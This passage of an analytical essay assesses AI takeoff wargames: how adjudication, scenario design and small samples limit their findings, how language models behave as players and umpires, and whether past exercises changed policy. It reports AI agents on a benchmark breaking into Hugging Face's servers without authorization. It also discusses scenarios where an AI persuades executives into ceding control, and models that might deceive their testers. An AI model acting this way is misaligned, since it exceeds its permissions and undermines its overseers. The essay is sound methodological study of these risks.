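Secrecy affects the count most for senior participants, because a serving minister or chief executive has more to lose than a student if people learn that they spent an afternoon simulating a war over AI. Military and intelligence agencies may have run classified takeoff games that no outsider can count. The Pentagon, which has run wargames for decades, has had the means to do so. Organisers who depend on donations have a reason to publicise large totals and to describe their guests as "policymakers", a word that can cover both a deputy secretary and a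 junior adviser.

Organisers could clear up some of this without naming participants. Smith and colleagues published the number of principals, staff and analysts in each of their four groups. If RAND published the same figures for every session, with serving and former officials listed separately, readers could see whether the hundreds of exercises have reached a wide range of decision makers or mainly analysts playing their roles.

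## What the outcome of a game can and cannot show

Even if a serving president, two chief executives and a Chinese minister took part in a takeoff exercise, the organisers would only have a record of what those people did in a game. Suppose China's team cheated on an AI treaty. Anyone who concludes that real governments would cheat too has to trust the designers' scenario, the players' portrayal of their roles, the facilitator's rulings and somebody's summary of the game. Any of these alone could have produced the cheating.

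### Where errors get in

Designers can slant a game through their choice of scenario. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how research teams pick the worst terrain and the most frightening version of the enemy, which pulls players towards the worst case. An equivalent AI takeoff scenario would have a rival three months behind and an AI already failing its safety tests. If players race under those conditions, we learn something about how people behave in a close race, but not how likely a close race is.

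League and Dawson point out that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life lacks. A real president can leave a memo unanswered for a month, but a player who has set aside an afternoon wants to do something every turn. The games may therefore exaggerate how often governments attack each other and how often they act on AI at all.

Roles affect how people read the evidence. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Babcock and colleagues found that role-players also interpreted the same briefing differently. Real officials have this bias too, so it may make the portrayal more realistic, but it makes the players' conclusions less reliable. Someone who leaves an exercise convinced that AI companies hide things may believe it mainly because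 they played the regulator. Organisers could test this by having people swap roles halfway through and asking again what they believe.

Someone then has to decide what the moves achieve. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, calls this adjudicator "the dominant player", because whoever settles the moves controls the reality that everyone else sees. To measure how much rulings can vary, Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had language models rule again on 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise. The exercise was about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each action had a claimed chance of success and a roll of a 20-sided die, and Epstein kept the original rolls.

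In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. The exercise's rules required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. A judge that could set its own target required a 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Running the same judge a second time changed 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes when judges could set any target, but only 3 to 6 percent when they started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it. The overall success rate showed little of this. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by only 8.

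These judges were machines, and a human facilitator may be more or less consistent. A five-round game of Intelligence Rising has 40 team actions. If, for example, a facilitator would rule differently on 15 percent of them on another day, about six rulings would change. In a live game, each changed ruling would also affect what the players did next. Epstein prevented this by keeping the sequence of actions fixed.

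Writing the report introduces the last errors. One of the four published findings from the exercise that Epstein re-ran depended on just 15 rulings. That finding appeared more or less often under most of the AI judges and in every repeat run. Readers can judge how well supported a conclusion is only if the report gives the number of rulings behind it.

Downes-Martin also thinks game reports concentrate too much on what players decided and too little on why. Reports on takeoff exercises should include the players' reasons, because the decisions themselves depend on the scenario, the player and the facilitator's earlier rulings. For example, if the president rejects a treaty because nobody can explain how inspectors would count the chips, that is a problem people can investigate without playing a game, and it remains a problem even if some of the facilitator's rulings were strange.

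### How persuasive may the AI be?

In the AI Futures Project's Optimal China game, the AI gained much of its influence by advising people, and a participant doubted that real systems would be so persuasive. It is reasonable to expect a very persuasive AI, since a system that exceeds people at almost everything would presumably exceed them at persuasion too. But the doubt is also reasonable, because persuasion depends on the listener, and a president has advisers, rivals and a lot of practice at resisting clever people's arguments.

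The facilitator has to choose how likely the AI is to succeed, and that choice can decide the game. Suppose the AI needs only one concession, such as the chief executive letting it manage the company's security. It asks once a round for four rounds, and the facilitator rolls for the answer. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance, the AI gets its concession in 94 percent of games. With a 10 percent chance it succeeds in 34 percent, and with a 2 percent chance in 8 percent, even if the humans play the same way in all three versions. A report that "the AI usually gained control" would then mostly reflect the facilitator's estimate of how persuasive an AI can be.

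Having the players do the persuading themselves doesn't show how persuasive a real AI would be. The person playing the AI has only human persuasive ability, and the other players come to the game already suspicious of the AI. Both make persuasion harder than it would be for a real AI, by an unknown amount.

A trial by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, gives a little evidence about how people treat advice from AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 six people worked out a response to a fictional international crisis with help from AI assistants. They consulted the assistants often and were generally open to their recommendations. Three quarters of the survey respondents said the assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four people responded, since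 three quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy.

The trial supports the assumption that people readily take advice from an AI they have no reason to suspect. It doesn't support the much stronger assumption that a chief executive would hand control of the company's security to an AI they had just seen fail a safety test.

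Organisers could play the same game at several levels of persuasiveness and report where the ending changes. If the humans still lose when the AI is no more convincing than an ordinary adviser, that result doesn't depend on the dispute over how persuasive AI could be. If the ending changes between 10 and 50 percent, research on persuasion would be more useful than another game.

### The best case for playing it out

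Edward Parson recommends role-play for problems whose stakes justify a large investment in knowledge but which are too complex for standard decision-making procedures. When several organisations can each do many things, one expert can't think through all the combinations. Avin and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes that recur across different strategies, and for decisions that determine which outcome the players reach.

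A game can show which questions deserve study without predicting what will happen. Suppose five groups play five different stories, and each time the outcome depends on whether the US government can inspect a company's servers. Inspection then deserves some study, even if none of the five stories is likely.

A game can also make people consider outcomes they would dismiss on paper. Avin and colleagues cite DeWeerd's finding that readers tended to reject any prediction that differed from their own, even though they would have accepted the same event after it happened. They also cite Duke and Geurts, who found that role-play in politics can reduce groupthink, where a group discusses only the options that are easy to carry out or get accepted.

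Green, Graefe and Armstrong's experiments on past conflicts support the bolder claim that people who play the roles with each other can forecast what the real parties will do. This is probably because decisions in a conflict depend on offers, insults and misunderstandings that nobody can work out alone. On this evidence, a designer who wants to know how Washington and Beijing would bargain over a pause should have two groups bargain rather than ask a China expert to guess.

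The experiments have an advantage over takeoff exercises, though. They use conflicts that are already over, so whoever writes the briefing can include the facts that turned out to matter. The designer of an exercise set in 2029 has to guess which facts will matter, and players can't respond to a fact that nobody thought to include.

Takeoff exercises also involve a series of linked decisions. Even if role-players got any single decision right two times in three, which would be impressive, they would get all six decisions in a six-decision game right only about 9 percent of the time. So the experiments give more support to a finding about one negotiation than to the story of how the world ended.

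Sceptics of AI wargames make the broader objection that players may just be learning the designer's guesses. Military games build on established models of how forces fight, whereas nobody has such a model of an AI takeoff. Defenders mostly accept that these games are more speculative, but they expect different benefits from them. Avin and colleagues themselves say that a role-play may produce no new insights, or none that apply to the real world.

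The conflicts in the experiments resemble some parts of a takeoff quite well. A president pressing a chief executive to hand over computing power is one person bargaining with another, and so is a Chinese minister responding to a treaty offer. If these negotiations keep failing for the same reason with different players, that should be some evidence about real ones. But we can't learn from bargaining how many months separate an AI that automates coding from superintelligence, or whether a model would deceive the people testing it. An outcome like "the humans lost" usually depends on both the negotiations and these technical facts, so the experiments support it much less than they support "the two governments couldn't agree on inspections".

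### What six games can rule out

Six independent games in which nobody nationalises an AI company don't show that nationalisation is rare. If it happened in 39 percent of all games of this kind, six in a row would still pass without it about one time in twenty, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05. By the usual 95 percent standard, these six games can't rule out any rate below 39 percent. For *n* games without a nationalisation, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

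| Independent games | If it never happened, the true rate could be as high as | If it always happened, the true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Even if the groups were independent, this result is compatible with slightly less than half of all such groups wanting to do so. In Intelligence Rising's 43 games, no team postponed a launch over imminent safety concerns. That result sets a much tighter limit, as it is compatible with such postponements in at most about 7 percent of games.

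Estimates are even less precise for outcomes that occur in some games but not all. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising remembered China moving against Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games. If that meant 5 games out of 15, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 percent.

These figures all assume that the games are independent, but they aren't. Three people facilitated all 43 and compared notes. Many of the players came through the same networks, and some may have read the same essays about how an AI race would go. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of games in each cluster and *r* measures how alike the games in a cluster are. If each facilitator had about 14 games and *r* were 0.2, the 43 games would count as about 12 independent ones, and the 7 percent limit would rise to about 22 percent. Nobody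 has measured *r* for these games, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

Even the corrected figure describes only what happens in the game. League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Likewise, if every session uses the same scenario, running hundreds more will show precisely how people respond to that scenario, however unlikely it is.

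A few games are much more useful for finding ideas than for measuring how often things happen. Only one Robot Insurgency group noticed that a rogue AI might have compromised the telephone system. If a quarter of all groups would notice this, ten sessions would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one group that did. One group is enough, because engineers can then check whether an AI could do this without playing the game.

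### Set beside the events of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face can be roughly compared with Robot Insurgency, which RAND had first run more than a year earlier. In both, AI agents got into computer systems without authorization, which raised the problem of who could examine the AI afterwards. In the exercise Epstein used, the lab keeps one phase of the incident in-house, and outside investigators have to seek access to it.

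The scenario matches the July incident less well in other respects. RAND's players spent their first turn arguing about who had attacked, whereas the July agents came from a known company's benchmark. The exercise about the incident mostly concerns what the agents intended and whether their written reasoning can prove it. A group preparing for an incident like July's would have done better to practise deciding what counts as evidence of an AI's motives.

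It took longer before RAND's 1995 exercise on network attacks could be compared with real events. The designers chose a plausible enemy, Iran, but by Lawson's account of the present war, they overestimated network attacks as a weapon. Someone who checked only the choice of enemy would call the scenario prophetic.

Matches like these are easy to find afterwards. If a scenario contains ten independent events, each with a 20 percent chance of happening in the next few years, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will happen. Organisers could make the comparison fairer by asking players, at the end of each session, to write down a few things they expect within a year and how likely they think each one is. After fifty sessions, RAND would have had several hundred forecasts to score, including those that turned out wrong.

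### Games that language models play

League and Dawson point out that language models could play hundreds of games in hours, while human groups need months to play a few dozen. This would solve the problem of small samples, but we could learn about people from these games only if the models play enough like them.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple AI race. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe development each round without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step, while Unsafe moves it one and a half steps and earns it more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a one in five chance of ending after each round. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, and the risk grows with the share of rounds it played Unsafe. In the middle of three risk settings, a winner that chose Unsafe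 half the time has a 30 percent chance of ending with nothing.

Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of 340 human players with 420 plays by seven models. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models. A researcher who ran the race with only one of these model families would therefore conclude that companies are reckless if it was Gemini and careful if it was Claude.

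GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average but wasn't a good substitute for people, because just over half of its plays fitted none of the eleven common patterns that the researchers found. People used all eleven, while every play by Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. This lack of variety is a serious problem for anyone who wants games to produce surprises, because a hundred copies of one model may never try an odd but successful move that someone in a hundred human groups might.

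A model can also make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but the test is worth repeating on any model before it plays, because its moves alone won't show whether it has this problem.

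Simulated nuclear crises have produced more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing.

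All-out nuclear war was rarer, so 21 games can establish little about it. GPT-5.2 reached it in two of its 14 appearances (14 percent) and Gemini in one of its 14 (7 percent). In both of GPT-5.2's games, the model had chosen something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated that choice to all-out war.

Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. Takeoff exercises have a deadline too, since everyone knows roughly when the session ends. An organiser who wants to know whether players would delay a dangerous launch could keep the number of rounds secret.

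League and Dawson got a different result with their two nuclear-armed states. Their models avoided war, even when one side got more nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they couldn't separate the effect of this instruction from other differences with Payne's games, such as letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a list. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one model could answer the question. If the instruction is responsible, takeoff games that tell each team how to win would be worth re-examining.

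The wording of a scenario can also affect the outcome. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers changed with how researchers worded the question. In one US–China wargame, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. In testing for the CIA trial, Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomacy even when Brennan and colleagues had given it a character that called for something else. A game that cast that model as an aggressive Chinese leader might therefore reach a treaty more easily than expected.

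Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. No AI takeoff has happened yet, but a model trained on *AI 2027* and the large amount of commentary on it might steer a game towards the same ending, and the organiser could mistake the repetition for independent support.

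Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in a War on the Rocks essay that games played only by models show much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson agree, but think the models are worth studying because governments will increasingly take advice from them. The case for studying models in games is stronger for takeoff exercises than for most wargames, because one of the roles is an AI and a person playing it has to guess how it would act. A language model in that role would at least be an AI itself, though a current model is not superintelligent and would also be playing a part.

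*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a workshop paper on simulations for policy, argues that people should use such simulations to explore possibilities rather than to predict the future, because nobody can say whether to trust the predictions. An organiser could, for example, have models play a new scenario a hundred times before any officials see it. If the models find a loophole that lets a team win in the second round, the designer can fix it even if the models don't behave like governments.

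### Language models as umpires

Facilitators are scarce, so using a model as the umpire may be more tempting than using one as a player. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a few seminars that tried this to speed up adjudication. The strict rules of the college's earlier games took up so much attention that they got in the way of learning. In a class, an odd ruling from a model may just give students something to argue about, but it matters more if someone intends to report the outcome as a finding.

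Epstein's results suggest that organisers should decide how much freedom to give the judge before choosing which model to use. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same judge, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. When the judge set its own targets instead of adjusting the rulebook's, disagreement between its repeated runs rose by 7 to 13 points.

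Instructions don't fully control how often a model departs from the rulebook. When told to start from the rulebook's number and adjust it where the arguments justified a change, Gemini kept the number in 93 percent of its rulings and Opus in only 16 percent. Using a panel of four models reduced the dependence on any one judge, but the spread of their opinions didn't show which rulings were fragile. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. The rulebook in Epstein's exercise derives its targets from the odds that players claim for themselves, so a judge that follows it closely could be reliably rewarding overconfidence.

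*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) examined language models in open-ended wargames, where players can try almost anything they can describe. Matlin's 2026 paper *Position* calls for an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, open to checking by outsiders, that a game's results are fit to inform policy. In an ordinary session, a player who thinks a ruling is absurd can object to the facilitator. But if one model plays China, rules on China's moves and writes the summary, the same mistake can pass through all three stages without anyone objecting.

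This standard is demanding, but much of the evidence for such a case would be easy to collect. For a takeoff game, it could include the exact model and instructions, how often the umpire's rulings on a second run contradict those on the first, how many rulings each conclusion depends on, and whether a different model leads to the same conclusions. The AI Futures Project's planned online game would need all of this before anyone used its tally of outcomes as evidence. Human-run games could meet part of the standard by having two facilitators rule separately on the same twenty moves and publishing how often they disagreed.

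## Whether exercises change what decision makers do

A tabletop exercise can be worth an official's time if it leads to a better decision later, even if it is a poor forecast. For that to happen, the right person has to attend, learn something and remember it. They must also still hold office when the decision comes up, and have a plan or a budget to act with.

### From the session to the decision

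If one of these five steps is unlikely to succeed, the whole sequence is too, even when the other four are strong. Suppose, for illustration, that four steps each succeed 90 percent of the time and the fifth succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, all five succeed in about 7 percent of cases. Raising one of the strong steps to 100 percent barely changes that result, while raising the weak one to 20 percent doubles it. Organisers report attendance more often than any other step, but it may not be the step that fails.

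Most of the evidence on learning comes from health emergencies. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of exercises for health staff and found that participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent afterwards. It wasn't clear whether this lasted or improved anyone's response to a real emergency. The health staff were also learning procedures that already existed. Officials in a takeoff exercise have hardly any established procedures to learn, so greater confidence afterwards could even be a bad sign.

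Researchers seldom check what participants remember after an exercise. A 2025 review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, covers 15 articles, ten of which describe and evaluate a single exercise. In one study of an online tabletop exercise about emergencies involving children, researchers surveyed participants again after one month and after six, but an official who plays an AI takeoff exercise may need its lessons years later.

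Officials who take part in an exercise may leave before the crisis it prepared them for. In January 2017, the outgoing Obama administration ran a flu pandemic exercise for about 30 members of Donald Trump's incoming team, including the future secretaries of state, homeland security and energy. Many of them seemed to take it seriously. Almost all the leaders who took part had left by the time COVID-19 arrived three years later, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a March 2020 New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda.

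*Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) covers 22 studies of exercises in which hospitals and ambulance crews practised for events such as explosions and plane crashes. None was a randomised trial. Thirteen reported changes that were made or intended, and the other nine reported none. Ledbury and colleagues suspected that organisers often treated running the exercise as the goal. These findings may not apply to AI exercises for government, because only two of the 22 studies were of tabletop exercises, and a hospital can usually rewrite its own plan, whereas an official may need a legislature to agree.

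*Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) found that organisations that frequently held exercises were better prepared. The exercises may have helped, but well-run organisations may also hold more of them.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1964

For four days in April 1964, about 45 people from the US government, military and intelligence agencies played a war game about an escalating war in Vietnam. They formed three teams and made two moves, with free adjudication, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). The game was part of a series that the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967.

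The results of the Vietnam wargames hardly changed across different scenarios, rules and players. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes games that kept ending with a bombing campaign that failed to make North Vietnam give up and a long, costly war. The games also indicated that the United States might need as many as 500,000 troops, about the number it had there by the end of 1967, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds documents from six of the games.

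Senior decision makers attended the games, and some learned from them. CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball both wrote that the games had made them less confident in bombing and escalation. Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had shown that they wouldn't work.

But Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. General Curtis LeMay and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also dismissed them, and one complaint was that they underrated airpower. Free adjudication probably made the results easier to dismiss, because anyone who disliked one could blame the adjudicator's judgement. A takeoff exercise that depends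 on a facilitator's view of AI is open to the same objection. Persuading one participant is also not enough if that person must then win over a colleague who played the same game and rejected it.

Johnson might have gone to war even after a full briefing. The historian Mark Moyar argued on a Hoover panel in 2024 that Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative was far worse. If Moyar is right, the cost of the war, which the games covered, was not what decided the matter.

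Publicity would at least have stopped McNamara from keeping the results from the president. Recent wargames about a Chinese attack on Taiwan were widely publicised, and members of Congress played one of them. But according to Schneider and Ganz, as of September 2024 the United States had not built up its stock of munitions in response, and Taiwan had not significantly changed its defence plans.

### Dark Winter, 2001

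In June 2001, a dozen current and former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base for a two-day exercise about a terrorist smallpox attack. They acted as the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as the president and Oklahoma governor Frank Keating as himself. They held three meetings that covered two weeks of the scenario, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, a page by the organisers.

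The simulated smallpox attack began with 3,000 infected people and 12 million doses of vaccine, and the players' decisions affected what happened next. *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) reports that by the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases and no vaccine left. Keating said afterwards that he had known nothing about a threat that could cause havoc in his state.

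The organisers wanted to shock influential people. After the attacks of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of the exercise and asked for a briefing, and the government ordered new vaccine "within the week". This account comes from Pitt Med, a magazine of the University of Pittsburgh, and the university had hired the organisers by the time it was published.

The dates of the government's orders weaken this story. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, according to an announcement by the US health department (HHS, 2001). In September 2001, it raised the order to 54 million and moved delivery forward from 2004 to late 2002. This may be the order that Pitt Med means. In November, the government paid $428 million for another 155 million doses, but by then real anthrax attacks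 had also occurred. The government might well have bought the vaccine without Dark Winter.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in autumn 2001 without the exercise, and every before-and-after story has the same problem. These stories are also a biased sample, because people keep talking about exercises that came shortly before a large decision and forget the others.

Dark Winter could still have influenced what the government bought. The real attacks used anthrax, and the exercise may have helped keep officials' attention on smallpox as well. It may also have had an influence through its organisers. D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped design the exercise, was running HHS's Office of Public Health Preparedness by November 2001. But Henderson had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, so he would very likely have taken the disease seriously without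 the exercise.

### Hurricane Pam, 2004

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent eight days planning the response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The scenario predicted 67,000 deaths, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina. Exercises normally test a plan that has already been written, but the planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they used this one to write the plan. A contractor turned the notes into a 120-page draft within two weeks.

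After FEMA found the original design too expensive, the organisers cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm, which they thought other studies and plans already covered. A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1 percent of what it eventually committed to the project.

A workshop on transport finally took place in late July 2005. The participants concluded that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a hurricane. The contractor delivered the draft transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina struck. The buses should have been ready at about that time, but no level of government had arranged them.

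The FEMA director, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans did not take part in the exercise. Senator Susan Collins contrasted this with a terrorism exercise that the governors of New Jersey and Connecticut had attended, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006). The three officials' absence can't explain everything, because a problem that participants knew about also went unsolved. The city's emergency chief told the July workshop, a month before the storm, that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

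The exercise did change some of the response. During Katrina, rescue crews used an approach from the draft plan: they took people to high ground, and others were to move them on to medical screening sites. The crews reached two of the three sites the planners had envisioned. FEMA's coordinator in Louisiana also placed the contractor's planners in the operations centres to remind officials what they had agreed. But many rescued people then spent days on dry ground without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

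This is better evidence of an effect than the vaccine order after Dark Winter, because we can match specific parts of the draft to specific things people did. Nobody knows how many lives the draft saved. Takeoff exercises might also have less effect than Pam, because Pam's participants left with a draft, while players in takeoff exercises usually leave with a list of plans they wish existed.

### Crimson Contagion, 2019

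Between January and August 2019, HHS ran a series of exercises about a fictional flu pandemic that began in China. The last and largest involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals over four days in August, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The virus was projected to kill 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies argued over who was in charge, and states didn't know how to ask for supplies.

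Officials concluded that HHS had no way to direct other departments in a pandemic and would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money. The country also couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines. The official responsible for the exercise signed the report's cover message on December 9, nearly four months after the exercise and about six weeks before doctors diagnosed the first American case of COVID-19. The government couldn't have built factories for these supplies in six weeks, even if it had accepted every finding.

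The New York Times reported that officials many layers down in the bureaucracy had done the planning, and that the warning never seemed to get enough attention at the top. The White House replied that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order to improve flu vaccines. If so, the exercise changed policy, but for a different disease from the one that came.

State officials could act on some of the lessons themselves. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, two people who worked on the state's response discuss how the exercise shaped it. They were assessing their own work, and the hosts evaluate exercises professionally, so all of them had reason to favor the method.

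A real outbreak had led to a more visible change. After Ebola, a review for the Obama White House led to a new National Security Council office for coordinating the response to epidemics. In 2018, Trump's national security adviser merged it into an office for weapons of mass destruction. If a separate office created after a real epidemic lasted only a few years, an afternoon's exercise on AI would probably need repeating for each new administration.

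### What is known about AI exercises

The evidence on takeoff exercises is much thinner than for any of these four cases, and consists mostly of what participants and organisers said soon afterwards. After the Institute for Security and Technology's session, Peter Huang complained that the government had no plan or manual, but also thought it seemed impossible to write one that covered every threat. He valued the workshop as a starting point. We don't know whether he already held these views before the session, or whether he acted on them afterwards.

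Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players of Intelligence Rising tended to arrive fairly confident about how AI would progress and came to appreciate how uncertain that progress was. This would be a valuable result, especially for officials who plan around a single forecast, but for now it is the facilitators' impression. They would need the surveys and interviews they promised to support it.

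The facilitators changed their minds too. Over the years they became more accepting of China winning a race to advanced AI, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. But they had run as many as 20 games each, while an official usually plays once. They were also researching AI throughout this period, so the games may not have caused the change.

The officials in RAND's European sessions came closest to describing something a government could do. According to Shamir and colleagues, they suggested agreed thresholds for a crisis and thought the state could use public funding and government purchasing as leverage to get more information from AI developers. In a year or two, anyone could check whether Germany, the Netherlands or France had made such information a condition of its contracts. Even if one had, it would help to know whether its officials favoured the idea before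 the exercise.

It is unclear whether any AI law, government plan or office began with a takeoff exercise. The easiest results to trace are more research and more scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology planned to use its session in a project on loss of control, and the AI Futures Project used its own games in writing *AI 2027*. CISA's 2024 drill with AI companies helped the two sides work out whom to call, but it wasn't about a takeoff. None of the accounts of these exercises measures what players remembered six months later, how many still held the same post, or whether their departments changed a plan because of the session.

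### Possible harms

An exercise could also change decisions for the worse. Some people are reluctant to run takeoff exercises for armed forces because officers might come away excited about what AI can do. The usual reply is that large armed forces are already excited. The US Army, for example, started inviting technology executives to its sessions on AI without a takeoff exercise prompting it to. The reply is less convincing for a smaller country whose generals have never thought of superintelligence as a weapon.

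Another risk is that a general who loses control of an AI in a game could conclude that the army needs a better AI. In the SIGMA games, players who didn't like the result similarly complained that airpower had too little weight. Organisers could reduce this risk by having the army's own system fail and by inviting the civilians who approve the army's budget.

Competitive games may also teach players to see AI as a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experience is mildly reassuring, since the people who had watched the most races became more worried about racing. RAND's players, who had no rival team to beat, asked for a back channel to Beijing. But both groups included many people who already knew the arguments about AI risk. Organisers could find out more by asking players before and after the game how likely they think China is to keep an agreement. If trust falls after a game in which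 treaties usually collapse, players may have learned distrust from an outcome that the organisers' rules produced.

A tidy scenario can also make people too sure of what will happen. Dark Winter's designers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, based on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, though they said this was not meant as a definitive model. If 3,000 people each infect ten others, and those people do the same, the third round of infection has 3 million new cases. If each person infects three others instead, it has 81,000. Whether 12 million doses of vaccine are enough therefore depends heavily on the infection rate, but a busy official is more likely to remember the 3 million cases than the assumption behind them.

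Officials who haven't done an exercise also have a scenario in mind, usually an unexamined one in which things go on much as before. Defenders of exercises can point this out, but it doesn't justify giving officials a single scenario to replace it. A facilitator could spend the last ten minutes of a takeoff exercise asking which of the group's decisions would still make sense if AI progress took five years instead of one.

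Organisers can also use an exercise to promote a policy they already prefer. Dark Winter's organisers wanted the United States to do more about biological weapons. They wrote a scenario in which it had done too little, then briefed the vice president on the result. An AI company could host a game in which regulators always act too late and only the company's newest model can stop an attack. The AI Futures Project both publishes a policy plan and runs exercises for people who might carry it out.

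Any briefing can reflect its author's views, but players in a game can at least challenge them. To do so, they need to know who wrote the scenario, who paid for it and what assumptions it rests on. Organisers who want to be trusted could also let a critic of their preferred policy write the second half of the scenario. For example, someone who thinks a pause would give China the lead could write what happens after the players agree to one.

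### A study that could settle it

An organiser with more requests than sessions could draw lots to decide which half of the offices on the waiting list play now and which half play a year later. Researchers would compare the two groups just before the second half played. Both groups would have lived through the same attacks, elections and AI releases, which would deal with the main problem in the Dark Winter story. A third group could get a two-hour briefing with the same facts, to show whether playing the game has any effect beyond that of hearing about the problem.

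The lottery should assign whole offices, since people who have played will talk to their colleagues. The researchers would write down beforehand what they planned to count. They might check whether an office has a written procedure for a dangerous model, a named official who can order a shutdown, and money set aside for outside experts. They could also telephone the office with a new fictional incident and time how long it takes to reach someone with authority to act. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which offices had played.

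Suppose 20 percent of offices would write such a procedure within a year without the exercise, and the exercise raises this to 40 percent. The study would need about 80 offices in each of the two main groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the exercise raised the share only to 30 percent, the study would need almost 300 per group. With one player per office and 16 players per session, 80 offices would fill five sessions. Players in the same session influence each other, however, so a careful study would need more sessions. RAND has run hundreds of sessions, so it would probably be harder to find enough offices than enough facilitators. The researchers might have to include state governments, allied countries and AI companies.

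Secrecy would also make the study harder. Officials had to keep the Crimson Contagion report in a locked container, and HHS released it only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. Plans for a rogue AI would probably be at least as sensitive, so some researchers would need security clearances. Officials may also not be fully frank about what went wrong. The National Academies list concerns about liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports, and note that there is no standard method for writing them. Some players would change jobs during the year, so the study should follow both the person and the office.

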